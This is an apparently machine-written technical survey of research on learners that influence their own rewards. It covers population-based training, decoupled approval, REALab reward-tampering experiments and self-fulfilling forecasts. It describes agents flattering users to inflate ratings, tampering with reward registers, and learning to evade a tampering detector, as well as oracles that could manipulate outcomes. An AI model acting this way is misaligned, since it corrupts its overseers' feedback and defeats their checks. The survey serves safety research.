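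In both unit tests, swapping brought the undesired behaviour down to nearly the level of plain gradient learners, and no Q-learner still cooperated most of the time. The exception was a population of 10 with copying after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Krueger and colleagues don't explain this. Perhaps a small population soon fills up with copies of one learner, so the rival that benefits often has the same policy.

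Swapping failed in their third environment, a simulated news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step:

1. The simulation draws a reader type, favouring the types most loyal to the service.
2. The recommender, a small neural network trained to predict clicks, chooses the top article.
3. The reader clicks on an article according to that type's interests, and the recommender learns from the click.
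4. The type's loyalty changes in proportion to its interest in the top article, and its interest in that kind of article grows.

The simulation is built so that readers change under any recommender, and the experiment tested whether selection makes them change more. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 recommenders at a time, with and without copying the most accurate ones every ten steps, and repeated this 20 times. With copying, accuracy improved faster, readers' interests drifted sooner and further, and the mix of readers changed faster. Typically, a single type of reader made up nearly the whole audience after a few hundred steps.

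At equal accuracy above 60%, recommenders in the copying condition had changed their readers more than the others had, so higher accuracy alone doesn't explain the extra shift. Below 60%, they had changed their readers less, which Krueger and colleagues take to mean that only fairly strong predictors can exploit the incentive. The results held only when the reader types started out about equally common and loyalty changed faster than interests.

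Context swapping made no significant difference to the shift here, and without copying it mainly hindered learning. In the prisoner's dilemma, the copies of the environment differ only in one previous action. But the news audiences became less alike over time, so swapping moved a recommender that had adapted to one audience to another with different tastes. Swapping would cause the same problem for an assistant that learns about its user over time.

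### Optimizers outside the training run

A stop-gradient constrains only the optimizer that applies it. Comparing trained systems by their results and keeping the best one is a second form of optimization, and those results include the effects of the systems' influence.

Suppose a company trains several versions of the two-day assistant with myopic optimization. Training isn't perfect, so the versions differ in their remaining probability $p$ of flattering on day one. If the company keeps the version with the highest two-day total, it rewards $p$ at a rate of 0.2, as ordinary RL does. If it compares only the latest ratings, it rewards $p$ at a rate of 0.5, because the day-two rating includes the 0.5 gained by flattering on day one but not the 0.3 lost that day. Population-based training in the unit tests also ranked learners by their last reward.

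The strength of this pressure depends on the kind of selection. Krueger and colleagues point out that population-based training is unusual in copying parameters as well as settings, and in doing so many times in a run. Ordinary hyperparameter search can favour manipulation only through settings, such as a learning rate that happens to leave more flattery in place. Companies that A/B test finished chat models on live users to choose which to release are selecting parameters directly, but from few candidates and at long intervals. In the prisoner's dilemma, small populations and long intervals were the conditions in which learners passed.

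Carroll and colleagues nevertheless suspect that repeatedly training and tuning recommenders on short-term metrics could favour whatever long-term manipulation is most profitable. This is a conjecture, and recommender companies rarely let outsiders test it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) observe that choosing a recommender always means choosing its effects on users. They propose estimating those effects before release, with a user model trained on past interactions.

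Retraining on logged data can let the correlation back in. Imagine that one version of the assistant always helped and another always flattered, each for ten days with its own users, and that every act of flattery lifts the next day's rating by 0.5. The helpful version's ratings average 0.6. The flattering version gets 0.3 on the first day and 0.8 on the other nine, for an average of 0.75. A learner that pools the logs and estimates the immediate rating of each kind of reply will conclude that flattery is better, even with a discount factor of zero. Yet on any given day, helping would have earned 0.3 more than flattering the same user. If the logs came from an assistant that chose its reply at random each day, the good moods would be spread evenly over both kinds of reply, and helping would come out 0.3 ahead. (Whether repeated retraining settles down at all is a separate question.)

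### Tests on larger systems

Nobody appears to have published results from either unit test on a large language model or a commercial recommender. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a post by one of the 2020 paper's authors, proposes trying that test on language models and explains why this is awkward. The tests evaluate learning algorithms, and a pretrained model is the product of one, so the experimenter has to give the model a goal. The experimenter could describe the game in a prompt, but the result might depend on the wording. Another option is to fine-tune the model on the game with a discount factor of zero. According to the post, failure after such training would be "fairly strong evidence that the system is malign", but a capable model might recognize the test, since the paper is probably in its training data.

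A commenter raised the further difficulty that a language model may cooperate with its future self only because it is imitating a far-sighted character from its training text. The reply suggested testing on material too strange to imitate, such as an invented language. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) lists prompts for a similar purpose, one of which tells the model that an unhelpful answer now will bring it much more of what it values later.

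*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) conjectures that a model trained only to predict the next token could also fail if it had absorbed functional decision theory, under which an agent cooperates with others that reason as it does. Such a model might predict one example badly so that later copies of itself get easier ones, as in the supervised unit test. The paper offers no evidence that any model does this. Experiments on learners whose rewards depend on their own policy are still small. For example, those in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) use single-state choice problems like Newcomb's.

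## Decoupled approval, 2014 to 2020

Myopic optimization withholds credit for an action's effect on later rewards, but it doesn't help when an action corrupts its own rating within the same step. For example, a flattering reply may put the user in a good mood before they rate it. Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents already included much of a remedy. Such an agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each available action if the overseer thought about it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. The overseer takes an action's expected later effects into account, so the agent can act sensibly even if it is short-sighted.

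The overseer may rate any action, including ones the agent didn't take. Christiano showed why this matters with an example in which taking one action raises all the overseer's ratings by 0.2, but the overseer always rates some alternative 0.1 higher than that action. An agent that learns only from ratings of its own actions would come to prefer the first action, because it gets a rating 0.1 higher by taking it than by taking the alternative. An approval-directed agent compares the two actions' ratings under the same conditions, so it takes the alternative. The drawback is that it will pass over a good action if the overseer can't see its merits.

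### Corruption that no learner can detect

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) distinguish the true reward in each state from the reward the agent observes there, and call the mapping from one to the other a corruption function. They measure an agent's regret as how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knew the true reward function from the start. No agent can guarantee low regret if any true reward function can occur with any corruption function, because every policy's worst-case regret is then at least half that of the worst possible policy.

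Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the proof pairs each world with another in which a state with true reward $r$ has true reward $1-r$ instead. The corruption functions differ so that the agent observes the same rewards in both worlds. It therefore behaves identically in both, and its true rewards over $t$ steps in the two worlds add up to $t$, so a high total in one means a low total in the other. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot observes the maximum reward whenever it stands in the shower. From its observations, the robot cannot tell whether its sensor has short-circuited or the shower really is the best place to stand.

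Everitt and colleagues construct cases in which an agent has nearly the greatest possible regret, even though at most two states are corrupt and the agent treats observed rewards only as evidence about true ones. This happens because the agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so if the observed reward is too high, the agent gets no evidence from other states that would correct it.

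Their remedy, decoupled reinforcement learning, lets the agent learn about the reward in one state while it is in another. If at most $q$ states corrupt what the agent observes, and it can check each state's reward from more than $2q$ states, a majority vote among those states gives the true reward. With one corrupt state, three observing states are enough. But the agent has to know such a limit in advance, because otherwise all the states might be corrupt in a consistent way.

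### Rating one action and taking another

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, combine Christiano's approval with this kind of decoupling. They begin with a slow but safe procedure in which the agent proposes an action, waits for the overseer's rating and only then acts. An action can't corrupt a rating that already exists. Decoupled approval aims for the same protection without making the agent wait. In its policy-gradient version, each step works as follows:

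1. The agent samples an action $a$ from its policy and takes it.
2. It samples a second action $k$, the query, from the same policy and independently of the first.
3. The overseer rates $k$. The agent has already acted, so $a$ may have corrupted the rating.
4. The training program makes $k$ more or less probable, depending on the rating. It makes no update for $a$.

Setting $k = a$ in the second step turns this back into an ordinary policy gradient on approval.

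In the help-or-flatter example, suppose receiving flattery raises every rating the user gives that day by 0.4. The assistant sends one reply, and the user rates a possible reply based on a short description.

| Reply sent | Rating of "help" | Rating of "flatter" |
|---|---|---|
| help | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| flatter | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Without decoupling, the user always rates the reply that the assistant sent. A helpful reply gets a rating of 0.6 and a flattering one gets 0.7, so the assistant learns to flatter, even with a discount factor of zero. With decoupling, the rated reply is chosen independently of the sent one. If the assistant sends flattery with probability $p$, the average rating is $0.6 + 0.4p$ for help and $0.3 + 0.4p$ for flattery, so help rates 0.3 higher for any $p$.

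The general proof takes only a few lines. It uses a model from a companion paper, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, called a corrupt feedback Markov decision process. In state $s$ the overseer's true approval of the query is $\delta(s,k)$, but the agent observes a value that may also depend on the query and on the next state $s'$, which its action has brought about. Uesato and colleagues assume that corruption only adds an offset $c_{s'}$, which is the same for every query. The expected update is then

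$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big].$$

The offset depends on $a$ and the gradient on $k$. The two are independent, so the average of their product is the product of their averages. The last factor, the expected score function, is zero because probabilities always sum to one:

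$$\sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Decoupling leaves the update that the agent would have received with uncorrupted approval. In the example, ordinary approval training raises the probability of flattery at a rate of $-0.3 + 0.4 = 0.1$, where the 0.4 is a shift term within a single day. Decoupling removes the shift term, so the rate is $-0.3$ and flattery becomes less likely. Methods that try outputs and reinforce the ones that score well normally bring the shift term back, but decoupling prevents this because the reinforced output isn't the one that affected the score.

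The overseer doesn't have to recognize tampering for this to work. However, the offset cancels only on average. When the assistant flatters and the user happens to rate flattery, that update makes flattery more likely. The correction comes from days when the assistant flatters but the user rates help instead, giving it 1.0. Large offsets therefore make training noisy even when they don't bias it.

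### Why Q-learning needs a correction

A decoupled Q-learner that averages the ratings it receives for each action can still learn to tamper. The agent's policy changes during training, and both the action and the query come from the current policy. In periods when the agent tampers often, it also queries tampering more often, so those queries tend to coincide with high ratings. Krueger and colleagues' Q-learners kept cooperating because of a similar correlation.

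Suppose the assistant flatters 95% of the time for 100 days and 5% of the time for the next 100. The average lift is 0.38 in the first period and 0.02 in the second. The first period contains about 95 of the 100 ratings of flattery but only about 5 of the 100 ratings of help. Over all 200 days, flattery averages about 0.66 and help about 0.64, although help was rated 0.3 higher in each period.

The correction divides the size of each update by the probability of asking about that action. Rare queries then count for more, and both periods contribute equally to both averages. The averages are then 0.5 for flattery and 0.8 for help, which restores the true gap of 0.3. The policy-gradient version doesn't need this correction because $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$ already includes the division.

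Uesato and colleagues proved that the differences between the learned values converge to the differences in true approval if the learner uses the correction and keeps a separate table entry for each state and action. They also tested a problem with two actions, where the overseer prefers one by 1 point and the other inflates every rating by 10. In 98 of 100 runs from random starting points, the corrected Q-learner favoured the right action more than 80% of the time. It did so in 15 runs without the correction and in none without decoupling.

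The uncorrected version often succeeded when tampering was unlikely at the start. Uesato and colleagues also generated 1,000 random problems, each with ten states and four actions. Decoupled policy gradients earned at least 80% of the overseer's own return in all of them, while ordinary approval policy gradients did so in 35%.

### Blocks that store the reward

Standard simulators can't test any of this on a larger scale because they deliver rewards through a channel that the agent can't touch. REALab, a platform built at DeepMind, instead stores each piece of feedback in a register, a pair of blocks in the same 3D world as the agent. The distance between the blocks along one axis encodes its value, so an agent that pushes or carries a block changes the feedback it will receive. Moving one of the blocks corrupts only the next reading, while moving the other corrupts all later readings.

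In the main task, Unlock Door, small apples in a large room are worth 1 each. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor, and collecting it ends the episode. The best strategy is therefore to gather the small apples first. The agents used neural networks, and most trained for about 100 million steps. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the number read from a register ever differed by more than 10 from the number written to it.

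A network that had already learned the task with secure rewards served as the overseer in place of a human. Its approval of an action was its estimate of the return that would follow, minus the average over all actions. This approval was not designed to discourage tampering.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary RL with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
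| Approval Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled Q-learning without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary RL with rewards out of reach | 6% | 14.8 |

Ordinary RL mostly ignored the apples and moved the blocks. The last row shows how often an agent disturbs the blocks when it gains nothing by doing so, and decoupled policy gradients matched that rate. Kumar and colleagues admit that they have no principled way to separate deliberate tampering from accidents, so comparing results with this kind of baseline is more informative than looking at the raw percentage.

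Most of the reduction in tampering came before decoupling. Switching from ordinary RL to short-sighted approval policy gradients reduced tampering from 78% to 18%, although the switch also gave the agent much more informative feedback. Agents trained this way didn't seek out register blocks, but if they passed one while gathering apples, they threw or carried it for as long as this raised the next reading, then returned to the task. Decoupling stopped this opportunistic tampering.

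Each figure is the average of two training runs. Tampering rates varied by less than 3% between runs for most agents, so the drop from 18% to 6% looks real. The rise in return from 13.4 to 13.7 is within the noise. Under ordinary RL, the tampering rate varied by 20% between runs, so these results are not enough to conclude that the detector made tampering worse.

The detector caught every episode with tampering when it was tested on an agent that it had not been used to train. When the designers used its output as a penalty, the new agent learned to spin between the two blocks and move each one a little at a time, and it tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes. If the designers had kept the detector out of the reward, they could still have used it to decide against releasing an agent that evaded it only late in training.

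Uesato and colleagues ran a second task, Seek-Avoid, in which the agent collects good objects and avoids bad ones. When the simulated overseer had learned to penalize tampering, all the approval-trained agents, decoupled or not, tampered in only 1 to 3% of episodes. An overseer indifferent to tampering often tampered on this task, and so did the agents trained on its approval. Decoupling prevents an action from inflating its own rating, but it can't prevent tampering that the overseer's honest advice leads to.

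Imitation learning agents did well when demonstrations arrived through a secure channel, but with registers DAgger earned about half as much and behaviour cloning about a quarter. The registers stored each demonstrated action as a number, so an offset that would cancel out of an approval update turned one demonstrated action into another.

### When an action inflates only its own rating

The proof assumes that corruption affects all queries equally. Uesato and colleagues concede that this assumption is too strong for many real settings, and they call an action self-aggrandizing if taking it raises the ratings of that action in particular. For example, flattery would be self-aggrandizing if it raised only the ratings of flattery, perhaps because a flattered user comes to like being flattered.

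| Reply sent | Rating of "help" | Rating of "flatter" |
|---|---|---|
| help | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| flatter | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Help now averages 0.6 and flattery averages $0.3 + 0.4p$, so training reinforces flattery when $p$ is above 0.75 and discourages it when $p$ is below that. An assistant that starts out flattering half the time learns to stop, while one that starts at 80% learns to always flatter. Decoupling still helps, because without it training would reinforce flattery from any starting point. But the threshold falls as the lift grows. A lift of 0.8 would lower it to 0.375. If an action took over the rating system and produced enormous ratings, training would discourage it only if it were already very rare.

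Christiano had described the same loop when discussing his proposal. If a hacked overseer would approve of hacking, an agent has a reason to hack the overseer if it thinks it probably will, but not if it thinks it probably won't. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a weaker guarantee holds as long as self-aggrandizing actions remain unlikely at every step, but they leave the proof to future work.

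REALab is an easy test of this assumption. Uesato and colleagues don't claim that their environments satisfy it exactly, but according to Kumar and colleagues, the registers allow only a constant shift in all later feedback or a change at the current step, not a lasting increase in the feedback for particular actions. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when an action permanently raises its own feedback.

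Other departures from the assumption matter less. If a good mood moved every rating halfway towards 1, help would rise from 0.6 to 0.8 and flattery from 0.3 to 0.65. Help's lead would shrink from 0.3 to 0.15 on those days but wouldn't reverse. If an action set all ratings to the maximum, there would be nothing to learn from until the effect wore off.

Keeping the highest-rated of several trained assistants would bring the incentive back, as with other short-sighted learners. In the original version of the example, a decoupled assistant that flatters with probability $p$ gets an average rating of $0.6 - 0.3p + 0.4p = 0.6 + 0.1p$, which rises with $p$.

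### Approval of actions nobody took

The overseer has to judge actions without seeing their results, and Uesato and colleagues expect decoupling to make this harder. With ordinary approval, the overseer can at least watch what happens after the action before rating it. With decoupling, the overseer must imagine what would have followed a different one. Uesato and colleagues assume that the overseer knows the environment well enough for the highest-rated action at each step to be the best one in the long run. In their experiments, a network that had already solved the task met this requirement, which few real overseers could do. (Work from 2025 onwards estimates an action's later effects by letting a frozen copy of the model continue from it.)

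This burden has the benefit of letting a myopic learner choose actions that help later. With ordinary ratings, the learner skips the lesson in describing problems clearly because the user rates it only 0.5 on the day. An overseer who foresees the 0.3 gained the next day would give the lesson an approval of 0.8, and the learner would then choose it over plain help.

But flattery on day one also raises the next day's rating by 0.5. An overseer who only predicted future ratings would give flattery 0.8 too. Someone has to decide that better descriptions count as a benefit and a better mood doesn't, and decoupling doesn't help make that decision.

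Even a good overseer may overestimate the agent's competence. The simulated overseer rated each action as though the best possible actions would follow it, but the agent would often make mistakes during training. The overseer therefore overrated actions that are good only if no mistakes follow. Uesato and colleagues would prefer approval that reflects the agent's current abilities, but such approval would have to change throughout training, and people might find it unnatural to give.

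The guarantees weaken with neural networks. In a table, an update for one state doesn't affect the others, but a network shares parameters between states, so a correct update for one can make the policy worse in another. The expected policy-gradient update is still the uncorrupted one, but nobody has proved that following it leads a network to the policy the overseer likes best. Uesato and colleagues suggest that the correction may be less effective with a network, which could explain why decoupled Q-learning tampered in 12% of episodes instead of 6%. They also leave open how an agent behaves outside training, where it may find new opportunities to tamper.

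### From blocks to text

Decoupling should matter more when each action does more. A single motor command rarely corrupts anything, but an instruction to a lower-level controller might start a long sequence that ends in tampering. Uesato and colleagues expect practical systems to use such high-level actions because people find them easier to rate. A language-model agent takes a similarly high-level action when it writes and runs a whole program in one step.

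A test on language models could start with Çağatan and Zhao's text gridworlds. When they trained models on these boards, neither finer credit assignment nor prompts that encouraged exploration closed the gap between observed and hidden reward. On the tomato board, where standing in a bucket makes every square look watered, GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 13.26 and a hidden reward of 3.41 before any training on the task. The bucket inflates the reward whatever the agent does while standing in it, which is roughly the kind of corruption that decoupling cancels. On the absent-supervisor board, by contrast, the reward function wrongly permits the shortcut. Kumar and colleagues class this as gaming a bad reward rather than tampering with a good one, and they designed REALab to study only tampering.

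Such a test would also need to check why an agent left its feedback alone. One version of Qwen3 got a nearly perfect hidden score on a board that measures whether agents resist interruption, but Çağatan and Zhao found that the model had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect and walked into it. Kumar and colleagues faced a related problem in REALab. In several experiments, they had to move the blocks closer to the apples because agents otherwise never discovered that they could tamper.

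When the action is a text reply, asking an overseer to rate it can have the same effect as sending it. An overseer can rate a plan to throw a block without anyone throwing it, but has to read a flattering reply to rate its wording. If reading the reply raises its rating by 0.4, flattery scores 0.7 as a query regardless of which reply the assistant sent, and decoupled training teaches the assistant to flatter. The user in the example avoided this by rating short descriptions, which hide the flattery's appeal but also many of the details that make a reply good or bad. A separate rater could read the full text, but this protects the training signal only if flattery aimed at the user doesn't also influence the rater.

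## What a forecaster learns when its influence is ignored

Decoupled approval keeps an action from inflating its own rating. A published forecast raises a similar problem, because people act on it and so change the outcome used to score it. The remedy is simpler when the score varies smoothly with the forecast, as squared error does. The training program can then differentiate the score directly and treat the outcome as a constant. Treutlein and Hudson note that sampling a separate query, as decoupled approval does, would help only with scores that have no usable gradient. A forecaster trained with the outcome held constant learns about a world in which people have read its forecast, unlike the counterfactual oracle, which is scored only on answers nobody reads.

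### A forecast that changes the odds

Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability $p$ that petrol will run short next week. Drivers who read a high figure fill their tanks early, so the true chance of a shortage is $f(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p$. With squared error as the loss, the average loss is

$$L(p) = f(p)(1-p)^2 + (1-f(p))\,p^2 = 0.2 + 0.2p^2.$$

This is lowest at $p = 0$. A forecaster trained through its influence therefore reports 0, although the chance of a shortage is then 20%. It does better with this false report because the report makes shortages rarer, and rarer events are easier to predict.

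A stop-gradient on $f(p)$ leaves only the direct term, $2(p - f(p)) = 1.2p - 0.4$, which is zero at $p = 1/3$. The true chance is then also 1/3, so the prediction is a fixed point.

| Forecast | True chance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.200 |
| 1/3 | 33% | 0.222 |
| 1 | 60% | 0.400 |

The false forecast prevents some shortages only by luck. If the chance of a shortage were $0.4 + 0.4p$, the accurate forecast would be 2/3, but a forecaster trained through its influence would report 1, and shortages would then occur in 80% of weeks.

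### Why ordinary learning looks backwards

In 2018, after Christiano asked whether the erasure scheme was necessary, Armstrong described a forecaster that reaches the accurate answer without an explicit stop-gradient. A forward-looking oracle picks the answer with the lowest expected error, taking into account how the answer affects the outcome. Armstrong's backwards-facing oracle fits a function to past questions and outcomes, then applies it to the next question. Without other information, it reports how often the event has happened so far. In the petrol example, this frequency settles at 1/3. Treutlein and Hudson proved, under mild smoothness conditions, that if gradient descent on the average past error converges to a forecast strictly between 0 and 1, that forecast is a fixed point.

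*Partial Agency* (Abram Demski, 2019) asks why learning so often works in this one direction, changing beliefs to fit reality and not the reverse. Demski defines partial agency as optimizing through some channels while ignoring others. Suppose a neural network could make the next question easier by doing slightly worse on the current one. In supervised learning, the later gain reinforces whichever parts of the network exploited the easier question. Parts that did nothing to make it easier gain as much as the parts that did, without the earlier loss, so the manipulation tends to die out. Reinforcement learning tracks how earlier actions help later ones, so it can reward the manipulation.

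Demski concluded that learning produces partial agency by default, because learners improve by doing similar things repeatedly and getting feedback each time. Selection between whole learners can work against this, as the population-based training experiments showed. His argument covers influence on later questions, but a commenter repeated the objection to the counterfactual oracle, that a network which had come to value low loss for its own sake might tamper with the present score. Demski agreed that short-sightedness may be a weaker property than the one he was after. In the petrol example, a network that valued low loss for its own sake would report 0 even if gradient descent had never rewarded it for doing so.

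### When retraining settles down

*Performative Prediction*, the 2020 paper by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, gave names to the two answers in the petrol example. With $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ again standing for the data that arise when people use the model with parameters $\theta$, they are

$$\theta_{\text{PO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}[\ell(z;\theta)], \qquad \theta_{\text{PS}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{PS}})}[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

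A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is scored on the data it brings about itself. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss when every model is scored on the data the stable model brings about, so retraining it on that data changes nothing. In the example, 0 is optimal and 1/3 is stable.

Repeated retraining fits the best model to the data that the previous model produced. For the petrol forecaster, each new forecast is the true chance under the old one. Starting from 0.8, the forecasts are 0.52, 0.41 and 0.36, and the distance to 1/3 shrinks to 40% of its previous size every round. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

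$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta},$$

where the three constants are as follows.

- $\varepsilon$ is the sensitivity of the data. If the parameters move by a distance $d$, the data distribution moves by at most $\varepsilon d$. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the amount of probability that has to move multiplied by how far it moves. In the example $\varepsilon = 0.4$.
- $\beta$ is the smoothness of the loss. The loss gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times any change in the parameters or in a data point. For squared error $\beta = 2$.
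- $\gamma$ is the strong convexity of the loss, the least amount by which it curves upwards in any direction. For squared error $\gamma$ is also 2.

Changing the model changes the data, which shifts the gradient by up to $\varepsilon\beta$ per unit of change in the model. Such a shift moves the minimum of the loss less when the loss is more sharply curved. Each round therefore multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, which is 0.4 here.

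If any one of the conditions fails, retraining may never converge, as Perdomo and colleagues showed by constructing cases where it doesn't. In one simple case, a forecast of at least 1/2 always prevents the event and a lower one always causes it. Retraining then alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and no stable forecast exists.

Taking one gradient step per round instead of refitting completely has a similar guarantee, with a tighter limit on $\varepsilon$. But small steps can converge where full retraining doesn't. If the true chance is $1-p$, retraining from a forecast of 0.3 gives 0.7, then 0.3 again, while small gradient steps approach 0.5. Treutlein and Hudson proved that small enough steps that start near a fixed point converge to it if the slope of $f$ there is below 1, however steeply $f$ falls.

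Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a bank that retrains its credit model while loan applicants alter their details to get better scores. Retraining settled within a few rounds when details were hard to alter, and diverged when they were easy to alter. They also proved that stable and optimal models lie at most $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$ apart, where $L$ limits how fast the loss can change, so a model that ignores a weak influence loses little accuracy.

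### Several forecasts that would all come true

A bank run can have more than one accurate forecast. Let $p$ be the published probability that a bank will fail, and suppose the true chance of failure is $3p^2 - 2p^3$. Forecasts of 0, 1/2 and 1 are all accurate. Near 1/2, the true chance rises by about 1.5 points for every point added to the forecast, so the convergence condition fails and small deviations from 1/2 grow.

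| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low start | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| High start | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The bank survives if the initial forecast of failure is 40% and fails if it is 60%. The update has no term for the bank's survival, so whatever set the initial forecast determines the outcome. A forecaster that took its own influence into account would do no better for the depositors, because forecasts of 0% and 100% would both give it zero error.

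A backwards-facing oracle can go wrong in more ways here because it fits patterns to its past data. Armstrong imagined one whose past data happened to show high values at even hours and low values at odd hours. It learns to forecast based on the hour, and people's reactions to its forecasts then confirm the pattern. For the bank, forecasts of 1 at even hours and 0 at odd hours would all come true.

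Convergence also doesn't imply a low error. Armstrong ran 1,000 simulations of an oracle that reported the average of everything it had seen. In the invented world he used, an output could have an average squared error as low as 0.25 without cheating. In 69% of runs the oracle settled at a fixed point where the outcomes were so variable that the error was 16. In the rest it got stuck at the lower limit of its range, with an error of 9. The error was higher after convergence than while the oracle was still learning.

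### How far outcome-aware forecasts stray

When forecasts have no influence, only an honest report scores best under a strictly proper scoring rule. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) finds that, when forecasts do have influence, every such rule has cases in which the only fixed point is not the highest-scoring report, even though the world dampens the forecast's influence. Under fairly mild assumptions about how influence varies, the highest-scoring report is almost never a fixed point, except perhaps at the edge of the range.

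In the petrol example, the direct term is zero at a fixed point, so the full gradient vanishes only if the shift term, $f'(p)(1-2p)$, is also zero. This happens only when the forecast is exactly 1/2 or has no influence at the margin.

For two outcomes and squared error, their limit on the inaccuracy of the best report is

$$|p - f(p)| \le \lambda\,\left|p - \tfrac12\right|,$$

where $\lambda$ is the steepest slope of $f$. The petrol forecaster reaches this limit exactly, with an error of $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$. In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated kinds of influence, the average distance between the best report and the true probabilities was 0.10. That is like moving 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. These were toy models with linear influence, so they say little about how large the errors of a real forecaster would be.

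With two outcomes and a known limit on the influence, a different scoring rule can bring the best report as close to a fixed point as one likes. But the penalty for the same misreport then becomes exponentially larger at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained on such a rule might forecast badly where those penalties are small. If there are several fixed points, the rule also still favours either the highest or the lowest. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule removes the inaccuracy, and for weak influence the remaining inaccuracy grows at least in proportion to the influence.

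### Regret and prediction markets

Oesterheld and colleagues make more progress by changing what the forecaster optimizes. All their proposals hold the outcome probabilities fixed while choosing the forecast, as repeated gradient descent does.

No-regret learning compares the forecaster with a rival who knows the true chance each week but not the outcome. Only the forecaster's reports affect that chance. If a petrol forecaster always reports 0, the true chance is 0.2 and its average squared error is 0.20. The rival reports 0.2 and gets 0.16, so the forecaster's regret, the difference between the two errors, is 0.04 a week. If the forecaster reports 1/3, its error rises to 0.222, but the true chance is also 1/3, so the rival makes the same report and regret is zero. Treutlein and Hudson proved, under some continuity and boundedness conditions, that average regret goes to zero if and only if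 the average gap between forecast and true chance also goes to zero. The forecasts may still move between fixed points for ever. If the rival were instead scored on the outcomes its own forecasts would have caused, minimizing regret would lead back to the performative optimum.

In a prediction market, many traders each submit a forecast, and the published figure is the average forecast, weighted by each trader's capital. Each trader is outcome-aware, but a small trader can hardly move the figure and earns most by being accurate. For equal traders in the petrol example, the equilibrium is as follows.

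| Traders | Each reports | True chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 20% |
| 2 | 25% | 30% |
| 10 | 32.1% | 32.9% |

The result holds only if there are no large traders. A trader with most of the capital can push the published figure away from the truth while the small traders' forecasts remain accurate. The model also covers only a single round and assumes that all traders know how the published figure affects the event.

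### Searching for a fixed point

A stop-gradient applies during training, but a capable forecaster may have to deal with its own influence later. Treutlein and Hudson consider a system trained on historical data, which its forecasts can't change. It learns an accurate model of the world and matches its forecasts to that model, and it is never rewarded for steering outcomes. Once people read its forecasts, its model has to include their reactions, so each forecast it considers changes the belief that the forecast should match. Treutlein and Hudson treat this as a game between the part of the system that sets the forecast and the part that updates the belief. The only equilibria are fixed points, but how the system finds one depends on the kind of reasoning it has learned.

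They warn that a forecaster trained with a stop-gradient may optimize outcomes to find a fixed point, with possibly bad results. For instance, if readers' reactions made every plain answer to a question false, the only answer to come true might be one that frightened readers into a predictable response. The safest forecasters, in their view, make predictions only about things they can't influence. Among forecasters that can influence what they predict, they still prefer those with a stop-gradient, because these report their beliefs and don't choose among fixed points to pursue a goal. Operators could also restrict such a system to questions with a single, harmless fixed point, but identifying those questions would require knowing a good deal about how people react.

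Armstrong at first thought a backwards-facing oracle posed little danger of manipulation. He reasoned that a manipulative fixed point might be a number whose digits encode a program that would make the number come true, along with a persuasive message to run it. Neighbouring numbers encode nothing useful, so gradual learning would be very unlikely to reach it. A commenter replied that this relies on the oracle generalizing poorly, since a more capable one could infer that such a number exists without having come near it. Armstrong came to agree, accepted that there are smoother routes to manipulation, and returned to the counterfactual approach.

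Another reply is that the system might not recognize itself. Demski had followed his essay with a parable about a prediction machine, the Predict-O-Matic. John Maxwell's *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic* (2019) suggests that the machine might model the Predict-O-Matic as just another object that makes accurate predictions. If it doesn't identify that object with itself, it has no reason to solve for its own fixed point. But Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, argues that believing in extremely good predictors could be enough to produce self-fulfilling prophecies. The machine would treat any clue about what such a predictor will forecast as a clue about what will happen.

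The erasure scheme would remove any reward for self-fulfilling forecasts, but it wouldn't prevent a capable system from working out that they exist. Historical data can't show whether training has produced an honest forecaster or an outcome-aware one, because both score the same on events they can't affect. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* counts generative models as oracles, so this problem applies to language models too.

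### Accurate predictors in use

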